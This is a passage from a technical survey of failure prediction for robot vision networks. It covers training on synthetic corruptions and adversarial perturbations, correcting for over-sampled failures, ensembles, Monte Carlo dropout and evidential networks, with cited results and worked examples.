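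Checking a random sample of the labels is unlikely to reveal the problem. In the lidar example, 200 of the 99,200 frames labelled as successes are really failures, so a person who checked 500 of them would find one mislabelled frame on average. It is more efficient to check the places where the supervisor is known to be weak, or to add a second supervisor with different weaknesses. An ultrasonic sensor, for example, can detect a glass door that both the camera and the lidar miss.

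## Training on synthetic corruptions and simulated scenes

As a primary network improves, it makes fewer mistakes for a failure predictor to learn from. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Triggering Failures*, using networks that label every pixel of a street scene. With an older network, the failure predictor ConfidNet had an area under the ROC curve of 0.819, against 0.801 for the network's own confidence. With a more accurate network, ConfidNet fell slightly behind, at 0.809 against 0.814. Besnier and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of errors in ConfidNet's training data.

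Many teams therefore create failures artificially, for example by blurring photographs. Blurring changes the pixels but doesn't move the pedestrians, so the original labels still apply. Engineers can then identify failures as usual, by comparing the network's outputs on the corrupted images with those labels. A tempting shortcut is to label every corrupted image as a failure without making the comparison.

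### Blur, noise, fog and exposure

Most corruptions are simple arithmetic on pixel values. Motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along one direction, and noise adds a random amount to each pixel. Hatfalvi (2022), in *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View*, changed the exposure of an image I with

I′ = αI + β,

and cut off the results at 0 and 255. For overexposure, α was between 1.5 and 2.6 and β between 0 and 100. With α = 2 and β = 50, every pixel value above 102 becomes 255, so all detail in the brighter parts of the image disappears.

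Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether synthetically corrupted images are a good substitute for images of real bad weather. For many networks trained on clear street scenes, they measured accuracy on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average accuracy on the synthetic images correlated at 0.76 with accuracy on the real ones. For snow alone the correlation was 0.87, but for fog it was only 0.35, and for synthetic brightness changes and real night scenes it was 0.27. Synthetic frost was a better substitute for real fog (0.68) than synthetic fog. This may be partly because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

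These correlations compare whole networks. A network that performs well in synthetic snow tends to perform well in real snow, but it could still miss different objects in each. A failure predictor needs the individual mistakes to be similar, and the study did not measure whether they are.

In Hatfalvi's experiments, moving to a new camera and new scenes hurt detection much more than training on synthetic faults instead of real ones. She trained blur detectors on public photographs that contained real exposure faults, synthetic ones or both. All three were about 86% accurate on other public photographs. On images from her robot's camera, the detector trained on both kinds recognised only 20% of overexposed pixels and 2% of underexposed ones. After retraining on the robot's own images, accuracy was 90% with real exposure faults and 85% with synthetic ones.

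### Recognising the corruption instead of the failure

If nearly all the failures in the training data are corrupted images and nearly all the acceptable outputs come from clean ones, a predictor can score well by learning to detect blur. It then misses the network's failures on sharp images and flags blurred images that the network handles correctly. As Dario and colleagues observe, a threatening input need not produce a failure.

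An ordinary test may not reveal that a failure predictor has only learned to detect the corruption. A test set might contain 1,000 clean images, of which the network fails on 20, and 1,000 blurred images, of which it fails on 600. A perfect blur detector with no information about the network would catch 600 of the 620 failures (97%) and raise false alarms on 400 of the 1,380 acceptable outputs (29%). Its area under the ROC curve would be 0.84.

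The control experiment uses only corrupted images, including those that the network still handles correctly. The blur detector gives all 1,000 blurred images the same score, so its area under the ROC curve is 0.5, no better than guessing. A real failure predictor would rank the 600 failures above most of the 400 successes. The images should have the same type and strength of corruption, because otherwise a predictor could score above 0.5 just by measuring the strength of the blur.

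Hatfalvi's tests include such a control. Her robot had to decide which blocks it could remove from a pile without disturbing the others. When her system detected blur or bad exposure in an image, it predicted failure for every block in that image. The counts below are calculated from the percentages she reports.

| Condition | Decisions | Correct decisions by the primary network | Alarms | Alarms on actual failures |
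|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 21 | 17 | 21 | 4 |
| Overexposure | 21 | 9 | 21 | 12 |
| Underexposure | 22 | 1 | 21 | 20 |

The blur detector identified every motion-blurred image, but the primary network made the right decision 81% of the time in those images, so most of the alarms were false. The same alarm rule worked well in the dark because the software could no longer separate the blocks by colour, and the primary network usually had no usable input. Hatfalvi acknowledges that she developed the blur detector separately from the failure analysis, and suggests training another network to predict failure from the detected blur.

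The part of her system that handled light direction and viewing angle did learn from recorded failures. She photographed 20 arrangements of blocks under three light directions and from three angles. On arrangements that had appeared in training, the predictor was 87% accurate for a held-out light direction and 82% accurate for a held-out angle, though she had chosen the best of 11 training set-ups by their test results. On new arrangements, accuracy was 77% for the held-out light direction and 42% for the held-out angle, where guessing would give 50%. These tests had only 37 and 29 decisions, but they suggest that the predictor had partly memorised the scenes.

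At the highest corruption strength, the network fails on almost every image, so a predictor can learn to detect the corruption instead of the failure. To discourage this, engineers can choose a moderate strength at which the network fails on perhaps half of the images. Each type of corruption then appears with both success and failure labels.

### Adversarial perturbations

Besnier and colleagues produce errors by calculating small pixel changes that will mislead the primary network. Their failure predictor, ObsNet, has the same design as that network and starts from its weights. It reads the image and the primary network's internal activations, and estimates the probability that each pixel's label is wrong.

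During training, the software picks a randomly shaped region of the image and changes only the pixels inside it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL) · Ω.

Here x is the image, L is the primary network's loss, which is large when its labels are wrong, and ∇ₓL gives the effect of each pixel value on that loss. The mask Ω is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, so only pixel values inside the region change, each by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The changes are so small that Besnier and colleagues magnify them 25 times to illustrate them. The training label records whether the primary network's answer is wrong, so a pixel that the network still labels correctly after the attack counts as correct.

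ObsNet was tested on scenes containing objects that were not in the primary network's training data, both with and without these attacks in ObsNet's own training. The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of errors.

| Test images | Unfamiliar objects | ROC area without attacks | ROC area with attacks | False alarm rate without attacks | False alarm rate with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
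| CamVid | Animals pasted into photographs | 0.891 | 0.909 | 54% | 45% |
| StreetHazards | Simulated objects | 0.897 | 0.927 | 50% | 45% |
| BDD Anomaly | Real motorcycles and trains | 0.817 | 0.828 | 62% | 60% |

The attacks helped least with real objects in real photographs. They may have helped more with pasted animals because a pasted animal, like an attacked region, is a patch that does not belong to the rest of the image. On the real photographs, the primary network's own confidence, which the network already produces, gave a false alarm rate of 64%, and the whole method's rate was about three points lower. A robot using either score at that threshold would distrust most of the pixels that the network had labelled correctly.

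The shape of the attack mattered, as attacking the whole image on CamVid reduced the false alarm rate only from 54% to 52%. The internal activations mattered even more. When training included no attacks, removing the activations raised the false alarm rate from 54% to 81%, while removing the image raised it only to 57%.

ObsNet also detects ordinary errors, such as wrong labels at the edges of objects. On unaltered CamVid images, its false alarm rate was 48%, against 52% for ConfidNet. This test did not include a version of ObsNet trained without attacks, so the improvement could come from its design rather than the attacks. When the researchers attacked a square patch in every test image, ObsNet's rate fell to 42%. Besnier and colleagues say they expected this, because they explicitly trained ObsNet to detect attacks. It therefore seems to have learned some features of the attacks along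 with more general signs of error. Besnier's later paper, *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation*, reports that pixel-level methods struggle to locate unfamiliar objects precisely. Its method gives each object a single score instead.

Training the primary network on the attacked images reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels on CamVid from 82% to 74%. A separate predictor leaves the primary network's accuracy unchanged.

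### Redrawing the image from its labels

In *Synthesize then Compare*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use the network's real errors and synthesize only an image for comparison. In their method, SynthCP, a generator learns to draw a realistic street scene from a map of pixel labels. At run time, it draws a scene from the primary network's predicted labels, and a second network compares the drawing with the camera image. If the primary network has labelled a pedestrian as a pole, the drawing contains a pole and the two images differ.

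The comparison requires a trained network because an image generated from correct labels can still show a blue car where the real one is red. Xia and colleagues obtained errors for training this network through four-fold cross-validation on the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. They tested it on 500 other Cityscapes images. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrongly labelled pixels.

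| Method | FCN-8 as primary network | DeepLab-v2 as primary network |
|---|---|---|
| Primary network's confidence | 50.3% | 48.5% |
| Trained predictor without the drawing | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| SynthCP | 55.5% | 50.0% |

The generated image helped, but by only about one point with the second network. It did not reduce false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of errors, probably because the generator renders some correctly labelled regions badly. SynthCP transferred well to a different primary network. When trained on DeepLab-v2's errors, it scored 53.1% on FCN-8's errors, 2.4 points lower than when trained on FCN-8's own. Xia and colleagues did not test the trained comparison on street scenes from other datasets or in bad weather.

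For unfamiliar objects, they replaced the trained comparison with a fixed measure of how much the primary network's features differ between the two images. On StreetHazards, this measure achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for the primary network's confidence. Both figures are low, partly because the unfamiliar objects cover few pixels.

### Simulators and generated scenes

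A simulator provides the exact distance and category of every pixel, so it needs no supervisor. It can also create scenes that would be dangerous or impossible to film. StreetHazards, for example, has 250 kinds of unusual object, including a helicopter and a dinosaur. But researchers often test simulator-trained predictors in simulation too. Rabiee and Biswas, for instance, used a simulated neighbourhood that was missing from the training drives. This measures transfer to new streets, but not to real cameras. Ramanagopal and colleagues' random forest transferred from a computer game to KITTI, perhaps because it used the positions and sizes of boxes rather than the images' appearance.

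The primary network may also fail differently in simulation. Hatfalvi studied a network that Ahuja and colleagues had trained on simulated blocks. She reports that its accuracy on real piles was 80% to 86% in their tests, lower than in simulation, and 63% on her own images. A team that collected failures in the simulator would have found too few, and would probably have missed those caused by real shadows and colours.

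Some recent work generates perception errors directly, without images. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce sequences of sensor noise that make a simulated car collide with another at a junction. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a faster version of this model runs while the car drives, and the planner accounts for the generated errors when choosing actions. This planner had fewer collisions and delays than a standard driving controller. Such a model can identify which errors would be dangerous in the current traffic, but it cannot use a camera image to predict whether they will occur.

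In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) generate videos of a robot failing at a task. The robot has to pick up a reel of electronic components with one arm, pass it to the other and place it on a stack. They take the arm movements from a recorded failure, insert them into a recording of a successful run and use a video model to generate what would happen next. A movement that failed in the original scene can succeed in the new one, so they label each video by what it shows. From 108 attempts they selected 75 failure clips, six of which showed a different failure from the intended one.

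They trained one detector on 66 real recordings and another on the same recordings plus the 75 generated clips, then tested both on a separate session with the real robot. The detector trained with generated clips caught 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the best one trained on real data alone. It raised no false alarms in 41 successful attempts, while the other raised false alarms in five. Because the test videos were all real, the detector could not have succeeded by recognising generated video. The result is encouraging, but the improvement is only five more failures caught, in one task with the same type of robot. For ReAP, Liu and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each real task, so their results do not show whether a monitor trained in simulation would work on a real robot.

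### Correcting for too many failures in training

A predictor trained on manufactured failures usually sees far more of them than it will in use. Its outputs then overstate the probability of failure, as they do when engineers give failures extra weight. If s is the predictor's output, t the share of failures in training and f their share in the field, the corrected probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × [f / (1 − f)] / [t / (1 − t)].

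If half of a predictor's training examples are failures, t / (1 − t) is 1. Suppose the predictor gives a failure probability of 0.8, but only 1% of the vision system's outputs in the field are failures. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.040, a probability of about 4%. The predictor would have to give 0.99 before failure was as likely as not. In Santhosh and colleagues' larger training set, at least 96 of the 141 videos contained a failure. They avoided part of the problem by choosing the alarm threshold on real recordings.

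The correction assumes that the proportion of failures has changed but that failures and acceptable outputs each look the same in the field as in training. Manufactured failures often violate this assumption. A predictor that has learned to treat all blur as failure might output a 99.9% chance of failure for a blurred image. With f = 1%, the correction lowers this to 91%, but Hatfalvi's primary network was wrong on only 19% of its decisions under motion blur. For a glass door that never appeared in training, the predictor might output 1%, which the correction would reduce to 0.01% even if the primary network always fails there.

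The formula also requires a known f and outputs that were calibrated on the training mixture. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 10% in heavy rain, an output of 0.8 corresponds to a 31% chance of failure instead of 4%. When these conditions do not hold, engineers have to label a sample of outputs from the field and measure how often the network fails at each score. Even a valid correction does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot help the predictor catch a failure that it ranks below most acceptable outputs.

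## Disagreement between network copies: ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need no recorded failures, real or manufactured. Both methods run several versions of the primary network on the same image and use the disagreement between their outputs as a proxy for error.

### Five networks, or one network run many times

The standard recipe for ensembles comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Several networks of the same design, with five as the recommended default, start from different random weights, and each trains on the full training set in a different shuffled order. At run time, every network processes the image and their outputs are averaged. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, as older ensemble methods did, worked worse in the paper's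 experiments, probably because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

For a quantity such as depth, each network m outputs an estimate μₘ and a variance σₘ², which is its own prediction of how noisy the answer is. The ensemble's estimate μ is the average of the μₘ, and its variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)².

The first term is the average noise that the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. A common shortcut keeps only the second term. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave worse uncertainty estimates than learning the variances as well.

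Averaging also makes the answers more accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so networks beyond the fifth reduced it only slightly.

Dropout began as a training technique. For each training example, the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and running the network T times on each input, with a new random selection each time. If ŷₜ is the output of run t and ȳ the average, the variance is

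σ² = v + (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)²,

where v is a constant that represents noise in the data. They showed that this approximates averaging over a probability distribution for the network's weights. A network that already uses dropout in training needs no retraining. The method also works for object detectors, although the software must then match up the boxes from different runs.

In one example, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict a value far beyond the end of the data. The ordinary network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the predicted value was still implausible, but the variance was large.

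Ensembles usually give better warnings than Monte Carlo dropout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. With dropout, the network was still highly confident about some letters, while the ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster as the researchers added networks. Two likely reasons are that dropout's sub-networks are correlated and that its results depend on the dropout rate, both of which the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists among dropout's drawbacks.

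### Separating doubt from contradiction

For a classifier, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two parts. If pₘ is the set of class probabilities from member m, p̄ is their average and H is entropy, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The first part is the average entropy of the members, which is high when each member spreads its probability across the possible answers. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and large when they give high probability to different answers.

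The table applies this to three invented images. Five ensemble members each estimate the probability of a pedestrian in each image. Entropies are on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for two classes.

| Image | Members' probabilities | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark shape at dusk | 55%, 58%, 60%, 62%, 65% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
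| Person in an unusual costume | 98%, 98%, 98%, 3%, 3% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Life-size poster of a person | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The first two images have the same average probability and total entropy, so a robot that uses only the average would treat them alike. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. On this reading, the robot should get a better view of the dark shape, and its engineers should collect more images of costumes.

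*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a real example of such a contradiction, in networks that identify birds from features such as leg colour. Five ensemble members gave one bird probabilities of 2%, 59%, 97%, 3% and 99% for having grey legs, and the system named the wrong species. Across the test images, disagreement about the species had a rank correlation of about −0.47 with correct answers. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of error, but many images did not follow the pattern.

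### When all the copies are wrong together

Disagreement between network copies can help predict errors only if the copies tend to make different mistakes. Researchers expect them to agree on images similar to the training data and differ on unfamiliar ones. However, the copies share their training images, labels and design, so they can also learn the same mistakes.

The poster in the table is such a case. All five members are confident and wrong, and they might give the same outputs for a real pedestrian, so no threshold on disagreement can separate the two.

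The same problem can be written as an equation for depth. If y is the true depth, the members' average squared error is

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² = (μ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)².

The robot acts on μ, so the error that affects its behavior is in the first term on the right, but disagreement measures only the second term. Suppose a glass door is 1 m away and the five networks estimate 3.90, 3.95, 4.00, 4.05 and 4.10 m because they respond to the wall behind it. Their standard deviation is 0.07 m. Under the bell-curve formula, the probability of an error above 1 m is practically zero, but the actual error is 3 m.

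Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a mild version of this when they tested digit-classifying networks on letters. The networks could only answer with digits, so they got every letter wrong. They agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1.

The amount of disagreement also depends on how engineers train the networks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the data leave part of the answer undetermined. In this model, the variance between members is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even though the data are the same. When the training objective fully determines the prediction, the disagreement falls to zero even if real uncertainty remains. The analysis places practical ensembles between these two extremes.

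Disagreement can therefore become uninformative in the very situations where a robot needs it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measures disagreement among five copies of a model that predicts how a scene's visual features will change after an action. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, close to the training data, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close the input was to the training data ranked the errors better overall than disagreement alone.

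### A comparison on stereo depth

Rabiee and Biswas compared both methods with a trained failure predictor on the simulated depth test with the 1.0 m tolerance. The primary network was GA-Net, which estimates depth from two cameras. The ensemble had three networks, and Monte Carlo dropout used three runs. The familiar test images came from new drives through the simulated city used for training, and the unseen ones came from the same simulator, in the neighbourhood left out of training.

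GA-Net outputs a depth without a variance, so the researchers assigned every pixel the same variance, tuned to maximize the likelihood on the training data. They also tested versions without this tuning. For the unseen neighbourhood, they also tested the averaged output of three failure predictors.

In the table, a lower negative log likelihood is better. The last two columns are again based on the assumption that the reported precision and recall are averages over failing and acceptable pixels. This assumption also reproduces every F1 score.

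| Test images | Method | F1 | Negative log likelihood | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Failure predictor | 0.69 | −0.87 | 80% | 5% |
| Familiar | Ensemble | 0.72 | −0.82 | 74% | 4% |
| Familiar | Dropout | 0.63 | −0.79 | 67% | 7% |
| Familiar | Ensemble, uncalibrated | 0.62 | −0.62 | 15% | 0.1% |
| Familiar | Dropout, uncalibrated | 0.49 | −0.62 | about 0% | about 0% |
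| Unseen | Failure predictor | 0.65 | −0.81 | 74% | 11% |
| Unseen | Three failure predictors | 0.64 | −0.81 | 79% | 13% |
| Unseen | Ensemble | 0.72 | −0.77 | 72% | 6% |
| Unseen | Dropout | 0.67 | −0.75 | 72% | 9% |
| Unseen | Ensemble, uncalibrated | 0.49 | −0.53 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Unseen | Dropout, uncalibrated | 0.49 | −0.53 | about 0% | about 0% |

On familiar images, the failure predictor caught more failures than the ensemble but also raised more false alarms. The results cover only one alarm threshold per method, so they don't show which method ranked the pixels better. The ensemble has a clearer advantage in the unseen neighbourhood, where it caught nearly as many failures as the predictor with little more than half the false alarms.

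The failure predictor had the better log likelihood in both places. Rabiee and Biswas attribute this to its training, which targets the distribution of errors. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret. The negative log likelihood of a yes-or-no outcome can't be below zero, so the reported values must be on some other scale.

The collapse of the uncalibrated versions is partly a result of the alarm threshold. If a pixel raises an alarm when its failure probability exceeds 50%, the bell-curve formula requires a standard deviation of about 1.5 m, and three similar networks will rarely differ that much. Once a constant standard deviation of 1.4 m is added, a disagreement of 0.5 m is enough. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so the tuning has the same effect as lowering the threshold. But engineers need recorded errors to choose the constant, which makes an error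 proxy less appealing.

The failure predictor took 17 ms per image and used 17 MB of memory, while the ensemble and dropout each took 245 ms and used 222 MB. The comparison slightly favors the predictor because it leaves out the one GA-Net run that the robot still needs. If each of the ensemble's three runs takes about 82 ms, GA-Net and the predictor together take about 98 ms, compared with 245 ms for the ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the dropout runs can be done in parallel without adding delay, but this requires spare computing capacity that a robot may not have.

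### Ensembles against one larger network

A team with enough computing power for five networks could instead train one larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement gives an ensemble an advantage over the larger network. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and three on ImageNet.

As expected, the members disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, the amount of disagreement was nearly the same. Disagreement therefore contained little information about unfamiliarity beyond what the individual networks' own uncertainty provided. The researchers advise caution in interpreting disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which should be higher on unfamiliar images even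 when the members' average uncertainty is the same.

They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, for which

ensemble's score = average member's score − disagreement.

Here disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. It equals the improvement of the ensemble's score over the members' average score, but it does not measure how much error remains. For the poster, each member scores 1.92, where 2 is the worst possible score. Disagreement is zero, so the ensemble also scores 1.92.

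The ensemble and the wider network both scored about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single small network for much the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones, about what one would expect from two ensembles of equal accuracy.

Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, partly because a single larger network can be hard to train to the same standard. Their results also apply less directly to a depth network like GA-Net. A single classifier already gives a measure of uncertainty through its output probabilities, whereas GA-Net outputs only a depth and would have no uncertainty estimate without disagreement between copies.

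### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of k networks takes about k times the computing and memory of one, so researchers have looked for ways to share most of the weights. In BatchEnsemble, all members use one large weight matrix, and each adjusts it with two short lists of numbers. According to *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), this reduces the number of weights in a layer with m inputs and n outputs from kmn to mn + k(m + n). With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and four members, that is about 1 million weights instead of 4 million.

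*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) compares several such methods on a vision transformer, a common design for large image models. The last two columns give the average area under the ROC curve for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Method | How it creates members | Accuracy, ImageNet | Detection, ImageNet | Detection, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
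| Single network | One member | 80.7% | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| Full ensemble | Separate networks | 82.2% | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| Packed ensemble | Small networks inside one large one | 79.2% | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| MIMO | One network with several inputs and outputs | 80.6% | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| BatchEnsemble | Shared weights with small adjustments | 80.5% | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off at random | 80.3% | 0.837 | 0.847 |
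| LoRA ensemble | Small trained additions to shared weights | 80.7% | 0.842 | 0.858 |

On ImageNet, none of the methods that need less computation than a full ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than the single network. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, three of them did better than the full ensemble, so results on small images may not hold for larger problems. Dropout was slightly worse than the single network on both datasets.

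Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting mistakes. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports how well a three-member ensemble of the same accuracy on ImageNet detected its own mistakes after its confidence was rescaled. When the ensemble declined to answer on the least certain 20% of images, it was wrong on 8.5% of the rest. It was wrong on about 17.8% of all images, so roughly 38% of its mistakes remained among the accepted answers. A robot that stopped whenever the ensemble declined would have to stop on 32% of images to reduce that share to about 19%.

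### Large pre-trained models

The ensemble members in *Torch-Uncertainty* came from three full training runs, each including pretraining on a very large image collection. Most robotics teams instead download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own images. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that copies fine-tuned from the same model tend to settle on similar solutions and lack the diversity that makes an ensemble useful. These copies also start with the same errors from pretraining.

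Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, create ensemble members from one pre-trained model. They split each weight matrix into a set of directions and let each member learn how strongly to use each one. This adds less than 1% to the number of weights, and they report results comparable to a full ensemble's on vision and language tasks. All members share the same directions, so a mistake caused by those directions would probably appear in every member.

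Disagreement can also be too small to be useful. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that the epistemic part of the uncertainty was much smaller than the aleatoric part for nearly all the models it tested. The problem was less severe for ensembles, and multiplying the epistemic part by a constant did not solve it. The paper cites earlier work in which the problem worsened with model size.

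*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured how disagreement changes with model size and found that it declines slowly, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A language model ten times as large would show 17% to 37% less disagreement. The error that disagreement cannot reveal shrank faster, so smaller disagreement in a larger model does not by itself mean that more of the error is hidden. Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for the large vision models that robots use.

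For robots that process video, *UfM* (2026) reduces computation by alternating between the members of an ensemble of depth-estimation networks instead of running all of them on every image. In an ordinary ensemble of ten, estimating the uncertainty accounts for about 90% of the time, energy and memory. The alternating version takes 24 ms per image and gave the best uncertainty estimates of the less demanding variants in the comparison. However, the robot still has to keep every network in memory.

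## Evidential networks: one pass that reports how much evidence it has

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need several network passes per image. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on planning a robot's waypoints, calls the resulting delay prohibitive for real-time use. An evidential network has extra outputs for uncertainty, so a single pass gives a prediction and both its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. These uncertainties are error proxies, because the network learns them from ordinary labels rather than recorded failures.

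### Evidence for each class

If an ordinary classifier gives a pedestrian a probability of 50%, the image may look like both the pedestrians and the cyclists in the training data, or it may look like nothing in the training data. To separate the two cases, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed a classifier that outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K classes. The other quantities follow from it:

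αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, u = K / S.

The values αₖ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean, pₖ, is the classifier's ordinary prediction. The distribution clusters more tightly around that mean as the total S increases. The vacuity u is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

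The table applies these formulas to three invented images, with the classes pedestrian, cyclist and car. Entropy is again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Image | Evidence | Class probabilities | Entropy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 60, 0, 0 | 97%, 2%, 2% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar object | 2, 0, 0 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Person half hidden behind a bicycle | 30, 30, 0 | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.70 | 0.05 |

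Vacuity separates the unfamiliar object from the half-hidden person much more clearly than entropy does. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* treats a lack of evidence as epistemic uncertainty and conflicting evidence as aleatoric. But the half-hidden person has the same vacuity as the pedestrian in clear view. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong about half the time on images like the one of the half-hidden person, and an alarm based on vacuity alone would miss those failures. A robot therefore also needs to check the class probabilities.

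During training, yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and the loss for one image is

Σ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1).

The first sum measures the prediction error and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero, so that an image the network cannot classify should receive little evidence. The weight of this penalty, λ, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could remove the evidence for difficult images before the network had learned to classify them.

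Sensoy and colleagues trained one evidential network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. They trained another on five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and tested it on the other five. The evidential networks' predictions had higher entropy on these unfamiliar images than those of an ensemble or a dropout network. On the five familiar categories, the evidential network was 83% accurate, compared with 79% for the ensemble and 76% for an ordinary network. However, the comparison on unfamiliar images used the entropy of the class probabilities for every method, so it doesn't show whether vacuity adds anything. The researchers tested vacuity only on the evidential networks, whose accuracy rose as they lowered the maximum vacuity they would accept in an answer.

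### Four outputs for one distance

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to quantities such as depth. Their network has four outputs for each pixel, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over the mean and variance of a bell curve. (This α is a single number and not one of the class parameters above.) The prediction and its uncertainties are

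- predicted depth = γ
- aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)
- epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1)).

The output ν acts as a count of observations. If γ = 4 m, ν = 24, α = 2 and β = 0.24, the aleatoric variance is 0.24 m², a standard deviation of 0.49 m. The epistemic variance is 24 times smaller, a standard deviation of 0.10 m.

Training rewards the network for giving the true depth a high probability and adds the penalty

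λ |y − γ| (2ν + α),

where y is the true depth. A large error with a large ν is therefore expensive. Amini and colleagues found that the network was overconfident with λ = 0 and too uncertain when λ was too high, and they list the tuning of λ among the method's main limitations.

They trained a depth network on more than 27,000 indoor images and compared how often the true depth fell within the predicted ranges with how often it should have. The average calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. On small numerical datasets, the evidential network took about 1 ms per prediction, while a five-member ensemble took 3 to 4 ms even with its members running in parallel.

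### Why the labels don't determine the evidence

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that training a network in this way cannot make it express its epistemic uncertainty correctly. Suppose 100 tosses of a coin give 70 heads. A standard loss is smallest when the predicted probability of heads is 70%, so the data determine the prediction. An evidential network also has to output a distribution that expresses how uncertain the 70% estimate is. The coin has only one true probability, so no dataset can contain a sample of probabilities to compare with that distribution, and the loss can compare it only with heads or tails. Images are harder still because each one usually has a single label, so the network has to infer probabilities from similar images.

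Without the penalty, Sensoy and colleagues' loss always falls as evidence grows if the prediction stays the same. With two classes and a prediction of 70%, the variance part of the loss is 0.042 for S = 9 and 0.0042 for S = 99. Infinite evidence therefore minimizes the loss, whether the network has learned from ten tosses or a million.

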